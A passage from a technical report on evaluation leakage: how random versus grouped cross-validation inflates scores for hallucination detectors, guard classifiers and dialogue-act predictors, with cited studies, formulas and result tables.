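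The inner folds need grouping too. With random inner folds, the developer would tend to select settings that benefit from siblings, such as a weak penalty on complicated solutions. The grouped outer folds would still give the resulting system a fair score, but it would perform worse on new sources than a system the same data could have produced with grouped inner folds.

### Test the finished split

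The migration team's configuration file specified a split by documentation family, but the script that made the split did not apply this setting. It treated each pair as its own component, which produced a random split. Only a test on the finished files can catch such an error. The team's new test compares training with validation, training with test, and validation with test, checking each time for shared reference identifiers and for identical reference text. The text check catches a text that appears under two identifiers. The original split fails all six checks, and the new one passes them.

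Checks like these cover only the sources that somebody thought to list. A supplement that takes little effort is to run a program that finds the training item most similar to each test item and copies its answer. On the original split, this program scored 0.222 and returned the exact reference answer for 47 test pairs, while no version of the agent scored above 0.163. On the new split, its score fell to 0.119, and it returned no exact reference answers. A program that copied a random training answer scored 0.087 on the original split and 0.078 on the new one, so the new test set is not much harder in general, and most of the first program's drop came from removing the siblings.

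### What regrouping changed in the migration study

On the original split, memory appeared to raise the agent's average score by 0.015 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.025). The gain was 0.023 on test pairs whose reference answer was also in training and 0.002 on the other 103 pairs. Without memory, the agent scored 0.142 on the first group and 0.146 on the second, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap.

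The figure of 72% probably overstates how much the memory was exposed to test answers, because the agent processed only 311 of the 1,099 training pairs. The memory also stores the agent's translations rather than the reference answers, so an answer could leak only if a stored translation resembled it. This happened in one version of the agent, where the three test pairs with the largest gains had all received the same stored example, which came from a training pair that shared their reference answer. Their scores rose from 0.07–0.16 to 0.64–0.72.

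Grynets and colleagues then reran the agent on the new split. The average score over test pairs was 0.149 without memory and 0.178 with it, a larger gain than before. But 88% of this gain came from one reference answer shared by 42 of the 374 test pairs. When each reference answer counted equally, the gain was 0.005, with an interval from −0.003 to 0.017. The rerun had an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.018, so a large benefit is unlikely.

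A developer has to decide how to average the scores as well as how to split the items. Weighting all items equally is right if future tasks will be concentrated on the same few topics to the same degree as the benchmark, though one large cluster can then dominate the result. Weighting all sources equally is better for a claim about a typical new source.

The rerun is good evidence that this agent did not learn, but weaker evidence about memory in general. None of the agent's training outputs passed the check for use as a positive example, so the memory supplied only examples of what to avoid.

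### Which scheme to use

Grouped k-fold cross-validation is the default when there are many clusters and none contains a large share of the items. Leave-one-source-out suits a few clusters that are each of interest, such as hospitals or datasets, because it gives a separate result for each and keeps as much training data as possible.

With thousands of clusters, leaving out one at a time becomes too slow. Qiu, Lake and colleagues (2024), in *Fast leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation using clustered Network Information Criterion (NICc)*, mention medical data with over 18 million recordings from more than 6,000 infants, where each candidate model would need more than 6,000 fits. They approximate the result from a single fit:

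$$\text{NICc} = -2\log L + 2\operatorname{tr}(J^{-1}K_c)$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, and $J$ measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the parameters move away from their best values. The matrix $K_c$ measures how strongly the clusters pull on the parameters. To calculate it, the analyst adds the pulls of all items in a cluster before squaring. Four siblings that each pull with strength $g$ in the same direction contribute $(4g)^2 = 16g^2$, whereas four unrelated items contribute $4g^2$, so the penalty for complexity grows when siblings resemble one another. The method covers standard regression models, including a simple probe, but it relies on a large-sample approximation that is doubtful for a probe with thousands of inputs and few documents.

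Some data have no clear clusters, only items that vary in how close they are to each other. For these, *h-block* or *buffered* cross-validation removes from training every item within a set distance of the test items. In a time series, for instance, Liu and Rue's method predicts one observation after removing a run of $2k-1$ observations centred on it.

Liu and Rue also offer an automatic version for users who cannot define groups. It uses a fitted statistical model to find and remove the items most correlated with each test item. The reasoning is that, for normally distributed quantities with correlation $\rho$, knowing one reduces the variance of the other by a fraction $\rho^2$. Knowing an item with a correlation of 0.9 therefore reduces the variance by 81%, while knowing one with a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%. They regard the resulting score as a measure of performance on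 a harder task, not as an estimate of error in any particular deployment.

A fourth option, Rabinowicz and Rosset's corrected estimator CVc, keeps the random split and adds the estimated bias to the error. It applies to linear predictors. Let $h_{ij}$ be the weight that the prediction for item $i$ gives to training outcome $j$. If deployment cases will be unrelated to the training data,

$$\text{CV}_c = \text{CV} + \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} h_{ij}\operatorname{Cov}(y_i, y_j)$$

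where $n$ is the number of items and $h_{ij}$ is zero for items in the same fold. In the earlier example with four siblings, each sibling has a weight of about 0.16 and a covariance of 0.3 with the test item. The correction is $2 \times 4 \times 0.16 \times 0.3$, or about 0.38. Adding this to the cross-validated error of 0.81 gives 1.19, the error of a system that goes on averaging items from an unrelated source.

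The correction can also handle an intermediate level, such as new classes in known schools, if the analyst includes only the part of the covariance that comes from sharing a class.

Rabinowicz and Rosset tested the estimator on simulated samples of eight clusters with 50 items each, where the true error on new clusters was 60.0. The corrected estimate averaged 60.1, whether they supplied the true variances or estimated them from the data. Ordinary cross-validation underestimated the error. Individual corrected estimates had a standard deviation of 12 to 13, so with only eight clusters, a single estimate can be far from the true error even though the average is accurate.

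| Scheme | What it removes from training | Where it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped k-fold | A fold of whole clusters | Many clusters, none dominant | Folds may differ in size and labels |
| Leave-one-source-out | One cluster at a time | Few clusters, each of interest | One fit per cluster, and noisy results when clusters are few |
| h-block or buffered | Test items and everything close to them | Items related by time, place or similarity | Loses data, and the distance is a judgement |
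| CVc | A random fold, as usual | Correlations that the analyst can model | Depends on estimated covariances |

For most language-model evaluations, grouped k-fold is the easiest of these to defend because it doesn't require a model of how the items are correlated. CVc is most attractive when regrouping would leave too few usable folds. Yuval and Rosset's extension to other losses and to neural networks means CVc can also be used for detectors.

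### When the data resist grouping

The most basic obstacle is missing source labels. Software may then treat every item as its own cluster without warning, as the migration script did. The developer can sometimes reconstruct the labels from file names, dates or shared text. *MemToC* needed both an automatic search and human judgement for its question clusters.

Near-duplicates cause a similar problem even when labels exist. Grynets and colleagues removed exact duplicates first, which reduced 156,465 PostgreSQL records to 9,041. Exact matching misses reworded passages and programs with renamed variables. A search for similar text can find some of these, and the developer can add each match as another link when forming the components. But a loose similarity threshold creates many false links and could produce another giant component.

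Any grouped score is unreliable when there are very few clusters. With five sources, fivefold cross-validation yields five results, and each may reflect the peculiarities of one source. Very unequal cluster sizes also bias the score, because leaving out the largest cluster may remove much of the training data. Rabinowicz and Rosset criticise leave-one-cluster-out for both problems and note that it also ties the number of folds to the number of clusters. A developer can limit the number of items from each source, or at least report the result for each source separately.

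When all the items from a source have the same label, a test fold may contain only malicious prompts. AUROC is then undefined, because there are no harmless prompts to compare them with. Putting several sources of each label in every fold avoids this problem. Pooling the predictions from all folds does too, but it compares scores from detectors trained on different data, which may not be on the same scale. If all the harmless prompts come from one source, no grouped split can measure how the detector treats harmless prompts from elsewhere, and the only solution is to collect more sources. Shulman's drone data had this defect, because only one recording contained no drone.

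### Can a grouped split be too pessimistic?

Ecologists and mapmakers have argued for years about whether holding out whole blocks of data makes models look worse than they are. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, recommend blocked cross-validation wherever data have a dependence structure, partly because models learn shortcuts. They imagine a lizard that spread from island to island from a single starting point. Climate also varies with location, so a model could use it to predict where the lizard lives even if climate had no effect on the lizard. The model would score well on a random split but could fail somewhere new.

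Roberts and colleagues also note that blocking can overestimate the error of predictions within the range of the original data. If the blocks follow a gradient such as temperature, leaving out the coldest block forces the model to predict for conditions colder than any in its training data. They acknowledge that few earlier studies had checked whether blocked estimates were closer to the true error and not just higher, but report that they were closer in their own simulations and case studies.

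Rabinowicz and Rosset give map-making as a counterexample to any such general rule. When a map is filled in from measurements at random points, each new point relates to the measurements just as a held-out point does, so ordinary cross-validation is unbiased. Blocking discards data, gives the folds different distributions and turns blocks at the edge of the map into tests of extrapolation.

In one disputed case, Ploton and colleagues (2020) used an inventory of 11.8 million trees to map forest biomass in central Africa (*Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*). Their model appeared to predict more than half of the variation in biomass under ordinary validation, but almost none under spatial validation.

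Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, replied with an experiment in which they treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon, about 930 by 1,640 kilometres, as the truth. They drew 500 locations, trained a random forest on them, and compared the cross-validated error with the actual error over the whole map. They repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the locations.

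Ordinary cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the locations were spread over the map, but too optimistic when they were clustered, because each held-out location then had close neighbours in training while most of the map did not. The two spatial methods were too pessimistic in every case, and with clustered locations their estimates were further from the truth than those of ordinary cross-validation. The worst was a buffered method that removed all training locations within 350 kilometres of the test location. Wadoux and colleagues expect that leaving out whole clusters would also overstate the error, but they did not test it.

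This is strong evidence against a large buffer when the goal is to map the sampled region, but much weaker evidence against grouping benchmark items by document. The map includes the places already measured and their surroundings, whereas a detector for next year's manuals will never be used on this year's. Holding out one manual also leaves others on similar subjects in the training data, as will be the case in deployment. The 350-kilometre buffer is more like removing every manual on a similar subject.

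The objection is stronger at higher levels of grouping. Leaving out a whole dataset changes the topics, the style and often the labelling rules at once. If a guard classifier will mostly receive prompts that resemble one of its training datasets, leave-one-dataset-out will probably understate its performance. A developer can check for this by measuring how similar each test item is to its nearest training item, and doing the same for a sample of deployment cases. If the test items are much further from the training data than the deployment cases are, the split is too severe.

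Wadoux and colleagues recommend drawing a fresh random sample from the area of the map instead of using cross-validation. According to Nowosad, Meyer and colleagues (2026), researchers agree that such a sample is ideal but still disagree about what to do without one. For a language-model detector, the equivalent is to list the documents or users it will serve, choose some at random, and label new test items from them. The developer then doesn't have to choose a grouping level, but has to pay for the labels and needs access to the deployment sources before release.

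## How can inflation be told apart from other differences between splits?

Subtracting a grouped score from a random-split score measures inflation only if nothing else differs between the two splits, and something else usually does. Keeping clusters together can also change how much training data the system gets, which cases it is tested on and how the evaluator calculates the score. Each of these changes can create a gap between the two scores or hide one.

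*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tests hallucination detectors on ScientistQA, a dataset with several questions about each person. One detector had an AUROC of 0.626 under a split by person and 0.808 under a random split. However, the first figure comes from cross-validation and the second from a single held-out test set. The paper notes this difference and describes the increase only as compatible with inflation.

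### What else differs between the splits

Grouped and random splits can leave training sets of different sizes. When the Django problems in SWE-bench are the test fold, 63% of the problems remain for training, compared with 80% in a random five-fold split. The smaller training set alone could lower the score.

Accuracy can differ between splits because their label balance differs. Suppose a guard classifier correctly labels about 90% of malicious prompts and 60% of harmless ones, whether or not it has trained on their sources. It will score about 75% on a balanced test set and 84% on one that is 80% malicious. If the grouped test set is balanced and the random one is 80% malicious, the developer could mistake the nine-point difference for inflation.

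The test items may also differ between splits. Full cross-validation tests every item once under either split, but a single grouped test set may cover only a few sources. In the migration study, for example, most of the gain measured on the new test set came from a single reference answer.

AUROC also depends on which pairs of items the evaluator compares. A random fold contains items from many sources, so many of its pairs combine an item from an easy source with one from a hard source. Under leave-one-source-out, each fold contains a single source, so it has no such pairs. The average AUROC can therefore fall even if the detector gives every item the same score as before. Evaluators can avoid this problem by comparing the same pairs under both splits.

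In the exchange published by Little and colleagues, Max Little suggested that a low subject-wise score may also reflect underfitting, because leaving out a person may remove an essential part of the pattern from the training data. For a system meant for new people, much of this loss is real, since the system will have no data on them either. The rest is an artefact of training on fewer people than the finished system will have, and using more folds reduces it.

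### Designs that isolate the effect

The cleanest design keeps the test items fixed and changes only the training data. The developer trains one system on clusters unrelated to the test items, then trains another after replacing some of the training items with siblings of the test items. Each replacement should have the same label as the item it replaces, so that training size and label balance stay the same. The difference in accuracy on the test items is then $a_1 - a_0$ in the earlier formula, and multiplying it by the exposure gives the inflation.

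Another design avoids retraining by scoring one fitted system separately on test items with and without siblings in training. The comparison is fair only if the same items appear in both groups. Repeated random splits can achieve this for small clusters, because the same item has siblings in training in some splits but not in others, so it can serve as its own control. But with five folds, an item from a cluster of ten has no siblings in training in only about one split in two million, so the developer has to remove them deliberately.

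When the original data are available, it is simpler to run both splits with everything else fixed. Sharma and colleagues did this for hallucination detectors, using the same answers, labels, features and training procedure and almost the same numbers of training and test items. They averaged over five random splits, which matters because single splits are noisy. On one dataset, their own detector's AUROC had a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points across grouped splits, because the test set contained only about 280 correct answers.

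Repeating the split doesn't remove the uncertainty from having a limited number of sources. To estimate that uncertainty, the evaluator calculates the difference between conditions for each test item, averages it over the repeats, and then draws whole clusters with replacement a few thousand times. The spread of the average difference across these draws gives a confidence interval.

### Opposite effects in dialogue data

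*The Neighbour's Label* (Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of design to study systems that predict the next dialogue act, which is what the next utterance will do, such as ask a question or confirm a booking. The input is a window of the five preceding utterances. Consecutive windows overlap heavily, so a random split often puts the window just before a test window, along with its label, in the training set.

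That label is the right answer if the next utterance repeats the previous act (a continuation) and wrong if the act changes (a transition). A system that copies the label therefore improves on continuations and gets worse on transitions. If $\pi$ is the share of continuations, and $\Delta_C$ and $\Delta_T$ are the effects on the two groups, the overall effect is

$$\Delta = \pi\,\Delta_C + (1-\pi)\,\Delta_T$$

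Amini and colleagues used three English collections: 3,000 dialogues each from SGD and STAR, in which a user seeks help with a task, and excerpts from the 139 meetings in AMI. The official splits of all three are clean, so the researchers introduced the exposure themselves. Their main learner was a simple classifier based on word frequencies. They trained it either on other dialogues only or with some of those examples replaced by windows from the test dialogues with the same labels. Over five repeats, chance decided whether each test item's predecessor was in training. They then fitted

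$$D_{tr} = \alpha_t + \beta L_{tr} + \delta L'_{tr} + \gamma N_{tr} + \varepsilon_{tr}$$

separately for continuations and transitions. Here $D_{tr}$ is the gain from exposure for item $t$ in repeat $r$, $L_{tr}$ is 1 if the predecessor was in training, $L'_{tr}$ is the same for the following window, and $N_{tr}$ counts other windows from the dialogue. The term $\alpha_t$ absorbs whatever is constant about the item, and $\varepsilon_{tr}$ is the remaining noise. The effect of the predecessor is $\beta$.

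On AMI, $\beta$ was +0.221 nats for continuations and −0.072 nats for transitions, which means exposure multiplied the probability given to the correct act by about 1.25 and 0.93 respectively. The signs were the same on SGD and STAR. Removing the two adjacent windows from training eliminated 84–93% of the gain on continuations, while removing two other windows from the same dialogue made almost no difference, so the benefit came from the neighbours rather than from general familiarity with the dialogue.

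Amini and colleagues also subtracted the grouped score from the score under an ordinary random split. SGD uses a ranking score from 0 to 1, so its figures are not comparable with the others:

| Corpus | Share of continuations | Difference on continuations | Difference on transitions | Difference on all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD (ranking score) | 13.5% | +0.018 | −0.015 | −0.009 |
| STAR (nats) | 9.9% | +0.141 | −0.051 | −0.031 |
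| AMI (nats) | 23.2% | +0.226 | −0.015 | +0.041 |

The formula explains the mixed signs in the last column. On SGD, transitions are 6.4 times as common as continuations, so the gain on continuations would have to be 6.4 times the loss on transitions for the two effects to balance. It was only 1.2 times as large, so the overall score fell. On AMI, the gain needed to be 3.3 times the loss and was about 15 times as large, so the overall score rose.

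The effect also depended on the learner. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which relies directly on the most similar training examples, gained much more on SGD continuations (0.201). RoBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned on the same task, showed no detectable effect of the predecessor, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

In a second experiment, two language models with about 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, received four labelled examples in the prompt. A search program chose the examples most similar to the test window, either from a pool that included earlier windows of the same dialogue (exposed) or from one that excluded the dialogue (filtered; for AMI, this pool also left out related meetings). Over 1,500 test windows per corpus, exposure had these effects:

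| Model and corpus | Continuations (nats) | Transitions (nats) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SGD | +0.46 | −0.63 | −0.011 |
| Mistral, SGD | +0.55 | −0.76 | −0.038 |
| Qwen, AMI | +2.58 | −0.55 | +0.036 |
| Mistral, AMI | +2.40 | −0.86 | +0.020 |

Qwen's change in overall accuracy on SGD is compatible with zero (95% interval −0.033 to 0.011), so it gives no sign of the leak. On AMI, accuracy rose slightly while copying became much more common. In the first of two samples, Qwen wrongly repeated the previous act on 34% of transitions with exposure and 10% without it. Amini and colleagues conclude that comparing overall scores with and without exposure is not a test for leakage, and they recommend reporting continuations and transitions separately.

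The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. Both language models were weak at the task, and stronger models may copy less. On AMI, their accuracy with examples was 9–16%, below the 23% that a program would get by always repeating the previous act. The search method also matters, since the word-based search found the predecessor for 98% of SGD windows, while a search based on a neural text encoder found it for 43%.

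The study also does not establish that published results are wrong. Amini and colleagues reviewed 78 earlier dialogue studies, of which 4 split their data by window and 22 did not make the unit of splitting clear, but they did not re-evaluate any of the systems. Some of those systems may also be intended for dialogues in which the earlier acts are known, in which case using those acts is legitimate.

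Researchers who have only the predictions from a random split can check for inflation by comparing, within each group, test items whose predecessor landed in training with those whose predecessor did not. In the study, this gave a difference of 0.225 on AMI continuations, close to the 0.221 from the controlled experiment, but 0.090 on STAR, where the controlled experiment gave 0.129. The comparison is more reliable here than in most benchmarks because every item after the first has exactly one predecessor, and chance determines whether that predecessor lands in training.

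Nearly identical examples with opposite labels can push a random-split score below chance. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained a probe to recognise when a passage contradicts what a model learned in training. Each example in the probe's training data came in two nearly identical versions, one with a contradiction and one without. The probe's accuracy at one layer was 24% when a random split separated the two versions and 56% when both stayed on the same side. A developer who expected leakage to raise scores would have misread this gap.

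### Text-only and nearest-neighbour baselines

To check what a score depends on, developers can also give a simple program only the text and compare its score with the detector's. If the program also scores much higher under a random split than under a grouped one, the wording of sibling items probably reveals some answers.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, compared 22 hallucination detection methods with a text-only baseline, using six datasets. They report that four of the datasets put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. Their baseline, TxtEmb, measures how much vocabulary the false and reference answers share, giving rare words more weight. Without access to a model's activations, it reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal dataset, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They flagged any detector that failed to beat the baseline by more than 0.05.

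They also reran their own probe, DRIFT, on HaluEval with answers the model generated freely, and its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. This supports their suspicion about the prompts, but the rerun also changed the answers the probe classified, so the prompt format may not account for the whole drop.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's verification table covers eight results with an AUROC above 0.85. To count as validated, a result had to beat TxtEmb by more than 0.05 and have a 95% interval entirely above 0.80. Three results passed, all on HaluBench, where the model generates its answers freely. They classed two others as partly valid and three as artifacts.

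The individual verdicts may be unreliable because some figures in the verification table conflict with the main results. One method has an AUROC of 0.97 on HaluEval in the verification table but 0.54 in the main table, and DRIFT has 0.89 on MedHallu in the verification table but 0.55 in the main one. Another method scored 1.00 on MedHallu, well above TxtEmb's 0.71, yet the verification table lists it as an artifact with a negative gap. That verdict may still be right, because the method uses pairs of correct and false answers, but it does not follow from the 0.05 rule.

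TxtEmb also captures only crude features of text. A detector that beats it may rely on textual cues that TxtEmb misses, and one that equals it may rely on different evidence. The strongest finding is that vocabulary alone is nearly enough to solve HaluEval, so high scores there are weak evidence that a detector extracts anything useful from a model's activations.

A nearest-neighbour baseline, like the answer-copying program in the migration study, tests more directly for leakage from siblings. But its score may not drop under a grouped split, even if siblings leaked labels under the random one. In the dialogue data, the nearest-neighbour classifier's overall score on SGD was 0.090 lower under the random split than under the grouped split, because most neighbours had the wrong label. The baseline is therefore most informative when the developer also counts how often the nearest item is a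 sibling and how often the two share a label.

### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels can reveal whether a system recognises sources, but only if the developer shuffles them before training and keeps one label for all items from the same source. Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled the test labels after training and got AUROCs of about 0.5. Any detector would get this result, with or without leakage, because the shuffled labels are unrelated to its scores. Shuffling individual labels before training also fails, because items from the same source then no longer share a label.

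In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) shuffled labels by person, so that all recordings of one person might change from "patient" to "healthy", and then retrained the classifier under a random split. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the disease, but a classifier that recognises the person can still predict them correctly. An average AUROC above 0.5 over many shuffles therefore indicates that the classifier is recognising the source.

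With voice recordings from 22 people, half of whom had Parkinson's disease, the AUROC with shuffled labels was centred on 0.95. It was no higher with the real labels, so the classifier had apparently learned little except to recognise the speakers. With tapping data from 22 people, the AUROC was clearly higher with the real labels than with shuffled ones, which suggests that the classifier had also learned something about the disease. Scores with shuffled labels tended to fall as the number of people grew. The method requires every source to have a single label, so it doesn't directly apply when each source is a question with both correct and false answers.

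A related check is to train a classifier to identify each item's source, which for pooled safety data would be the dataset it came from. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* describes such a test on brain recordings from people with and without depression. The researchers trained a classifier only to recognise people, then looked up the diagnosis of each person it identified. This separated the two groups perfectly. A classifier trained to predict the diagnosis had an AUROC of 0.9996 under a random split, and still reached 0.939 when the researchers split by person. Source recognition can therefore be enough to explain a random-split score even when the data contain a strong real signal.

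### Within-cluster AUROC

When sources have mixed labels, the evaluator can compare only items from the same source. Let $P_c$ and $N_c$ be the positive and negative items in cluster $c$, and $s_i$ the detector's score for item $i$. The within-cluster AUROC is

$$\frac{\sum_c\sum_{i\in P_c}\sum_{j\in N_c}\left[\mathbb{1}(s_i>s_j)+\tfrac12\mathbb{1}(s_i=s_j)\right]}{\sum_c |P_c|\,|N_c|}$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The result is the share of within-cluster pairs that the detector ranks correctly, with ties counting as half.

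Suppose a model gives nine false answers and one correct answer to a hard question, and one false and nine correct answers to an easy one. A detector scores every answer to the hard question 0.9 and every answer to the easy question 0.1. Its ordinary AUROC is 0.90, but its within-cluster AUROC is 0.5, because all 18 pairs of a false and a correct answer to the same question are ties.

Sharma and colleagues calculated both measures under a split by question. On TruthfulQA answers from Qwen2.5, the earlier detector HARP fell from 0.775 to 0.678, while their own detector fell from 0.878 to 0.821, so more of HARP's score came from differences between questions. The test questions were new, so this is not sibling leakage. A detector that identifies hard questions is useful for deciding which questions to send to a person, but not for choosing the best of ten answers to one question.

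The measure leaves out clusters with only one label and gives most weight to evenly mixed ones, because five correct and five incorrect answers make 25 pairs, while nine and one make only nine. It also doesn't remove shortcuts that vary within a cluster. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe that read a model's internal states before the final answer ranked the correct attempt above the incorrect one in 74% of pairs from the same question. In a second set of 237 pairs, it did so in 76% of the 185 pairs where the incorrect attempt committed to an answer earlier, but in only 52% of the others. The probe may have detected when the model commits to an answer more than whether the answer is correct.

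### An example of cancellation

Suppose a developer tests a next-act predictor on the same 1,000 items under both splits, with equal training sizes. A quarter of the items are continuations. Exposure raises accuracy on these by 30 percentage points and lowers it on transitions by 10:

| Items | Number | Correct, grouped split | Correct, random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 250 | 100 (40%) | 175 (70%) |
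| Transitions | 750 | 450 (60%) | 375 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 550 (55%) | 550 (55%) |

The measured inflation is $0.25 \times 30 - 0.75 \times 10 = 0$ points, even though at least 150 predictions have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the developer then uses the system on new dialogues where half the items are continuations, the expected accuracy is 60% based on the random-split results and 50% based on the grouped results.

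## How much do shared questions, people and documents inflate hallucination and error detectors?

Four studies have compared scores from random and grouped splits for detectors of false answers or broken rules. The inflation they found ranges from none to about 0.20 AUROC, and it can differ more than tenfold between two detectors tested on the same questions.

### How a detector learns from activations

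Most of these detectors are probes. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, describes a simple one, which predicts whether a language model has correctly answered a numerical question about a company's financial filings. The model generates an answer, and a program marks it by comparing it with the known figure. As it generates the answer, the model represents each token (a word or part of a word) at each of its layers by a vector of about 4,000 numbers. Wang takes the vectors from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, averages them over the answer, and converts the average into a score:

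$$\bar h = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T} h_t, \qquad m = \sigma(w^\top \bar h + b)$$

Here $T$ is the set of tokens in the answer and $h_t$ is the vector for token $t$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $m$ is high for correct answers and low for wrong ones.

This procedure lets the probe use anything that predicts the training labels, not only signs of error. The vector for each answer token depends on all the text before it, including the question, so the average of these vectors also carries information about topic and wording. To test how well a probe could do from wording alone, Wang trained the same kind of probe on activations from an untrained, randomly initialised copy of Qwen3-8B. It still reached an AUROC of 0.625. The folds in that test were split by question, so some of the 0.625 may come from filings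 that appeared in both training and test.

Ten sampled answers to one question form a cluster because they share a prompt, and their labels tend to agree. Suppose a model names the wrong author of a novel in nine answers out of ten. If seven of the wrong answers are in the training set, a detector can learn that activations like those this question produces usually go with a false answer. It can then flag the two held-out wrong answers without detecting any error in them.

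The answers may also be nearly identical. Sharma and colleagues generated theirs by beam search, which keeps the ten most promising continuations at each step and often returns texts that differ by only a few words. A random split may then put near-copies with the same label in both the training and test sets.

### Ten answers to one question

Sharma and colleagues measured the effect with two language models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B, on four sets of questions: TruthfulQA (817 questions), TriviaQA (9,960), NQ-Open (3,610) and TyDiQA-GP (440, each with a passage containing the answer). They marked an answer correct if it was close enough to a reference answer on either of two automatic similarity measures. For training, they used only questions the model answered correctly at least once in ten attempts, and put 75% of these data in the training set.

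When they split by answer, a question appeared on both sides unless all ten of its answers landed together. The probability of appearing on both sides is

$$1 - 0.75^{10} - 0.25^{10} \approx 0.944$$

and the measured share on TruthfulQA and TyDiQA-GP was 92.6% to 95.7%. Exposure was higher still. Nearly all the remaining questions had all ten answers in training, so they contributed nothing to the test. A test answer to one of these questions lacked a sibling in training only if the other nine answers were also in the test set, which has a probability of $0.25^9$, or about 1 in 260,000.

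Questions that the model never answered correctly appeared only in the test set, so training included none of their answers, all of which counted as false. But AUROC compares false answers with correct ones, and every correct answer came from a question that was eligible for training. Nearly every comparison therefore involved at least one exposed answer.

The study covered three trained detectors:

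- LOTUS, the team's own detector, summarises the activations from nine middle layers, compresses the summaries to 896 numbers and passes them to a random forest.
- HARP, an earlier detector, takes 256 numbers per token from the final layer, scores each token with a small neural network and uses the highest score for the whole answer.
- ACT-ViT, also earlier, treats the activations across layers and tokens somewhat like an image and classifies them with a small transformer, the type of network used in language models.

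Each cell below gives the AUROC under the split by question, then under the split by answer, with the gain in points:

| Model and questions | HARP | LOTUS | ACT-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, NQ-Open | 0.677 → 0.810 (+13.3) | 0.793 → 0.911 (+11.9) | 0.791 → 0.829 (+3.8) |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 0.775 → 0.852 (+7.6) | 0.878 → 0.940 (+6.2) | 0.854 → 0.876 (+2.2) |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.888 → 0.925 (+3.8) | 0.917 → 0.941 (+2.4) | 0.928 → 0.936 (+0.8) |
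| Qwen, TyDiQA-GP | 0.799 → 0.918 (+11.9) | 0.879 → 0.947 (+6.9) | 0.828 → 0.868 (+4.0) |
| Llama, NQ-Open | 0.806 → 0.866 (+6.0) | 0.854 → 0.920 (+6.6) | 0.830 → 0.874 (+4.4) |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 0.796 → 0.848 (+5.3) | 0.892 → 0.944 (+5.2) | 0.891 → 0.907 (+1.6) |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.825 → 0.881 (+5.5) | 0.847 → 0.895 (+4.8) | 0.878 → 0.897 (+1.9) |
| Llama, TyDiQA-GP | 0.750 → 0.857 (+10.7) | 0.825 → 0.901 (+7.6) | 0.794 → 0.847 (+5.3) |

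All 24 gains are positive. They average 8.0 points for HARP, 6.4 for LOTUS and 3.0 for ACT-ViT, so the choice of split can also affect which detector appears better. Individual cells are less reliable than these averages, particularly for Qwen on NQ-Open, where the test sets contained few correct answers.

This is the best available evidence on hallucination detectors, because almost nothing changed except the split. The training and test sets are almost the same size under either split, so a reader cannot tell from the usual dataset summary which one a paper used.

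The released HARP code splits by answer, and ACT-ViT does something similar. For Qwen, HARP's published AUROCs on the four sets are 4 to 16 points higher than what Sharma and colleagues got when they split by question. When they ran the released code once on their own answers, keeping its split, the results differed from the published ones by −1.8 to +3.5 points. This suggests the split accounts for much of the gap. For Llama, however, their results with the released split were 1.0 to 4.8 points below the published ones, and they could not find the cause. The gains in the table are therefore a better measure of inflation than the gap from the published scores.

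### Several questions about one person

The gains can be even larger when the shared source is a person. In ScientistQA, each question gives facts about a scientist and asks which of two people they describe. *When the Wrong Key Wins* compares two detectors that predict whether a language model chose correctly.

One detector is a small neural network that takes activations from the middle layers as input. The other measures how the model's preference between the two candidates changes when parts of the question are missing. It neutralises two words at a time, deletes the pair with the strongest effect, and repeats the procedure on the shortened question. A logistic regression then combines 47 numbers describing these changes with 80 numbers compressed from the model's activations.

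The table gives AUROCs under a split by person, then under a random split. "Facts known" means questions where a separate test showed that the model knew the relevant facts.

| Model and questions | Perturbation detector | Activation network |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, facts known | 0.908 → 0.917 (+0.9) | 0.765 → 0.904 (+13.9) |
| Mistral, facts known | 0.824 → 0.846 (+2.2) | 0.681 → 0.867 (+18.6) |
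| Qwen, facts known | 0.861 → 0.887 (+2.6) | 0.713 → 0.863 (+15.0) |
| Llama, all questions | 0.794 → 0.819 (+2.5) | 0.626 → 0.808 (+18.2) |
| Mistral, all questions | 0.739 → 0.789 (+5.0) | 0.585 → 0.788 (+20.3) |
| Qwen, all questions | 0.720 → 0.768 (+4.8) | 0.565 → 0.783 (+21.8) |

On the full set, the activation network is not far above chance when tested on people who were not in its training data, but it looks moderately useful under a random split.

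The paper's text does not fully agree with its table. For the activation network on Llama, the text gives grouped scores of 0.730 and 0.646, while the table gives 0.765 and 0.626. The gains are therefore 17.4 and 16.4 points using the text's scores, and 13.9 and 18.2 using the table's. The text's figures match the paper's main table of results, so they may come from the main experiment rather than the run that kept the detector's configuration fixed. The text also states that the comparison was not completed for Mistral and Qwen, although the table has results for both. The gain for Llama is about 14 points or more on either version, but the second decimal of any of these figures is not very reliable.

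The paper also acknowledges that the grouped scores come from cross-validation and the random ones from held-out test sets. Pooling predictions from five separately trained detectors may have lowered the grouped scores.

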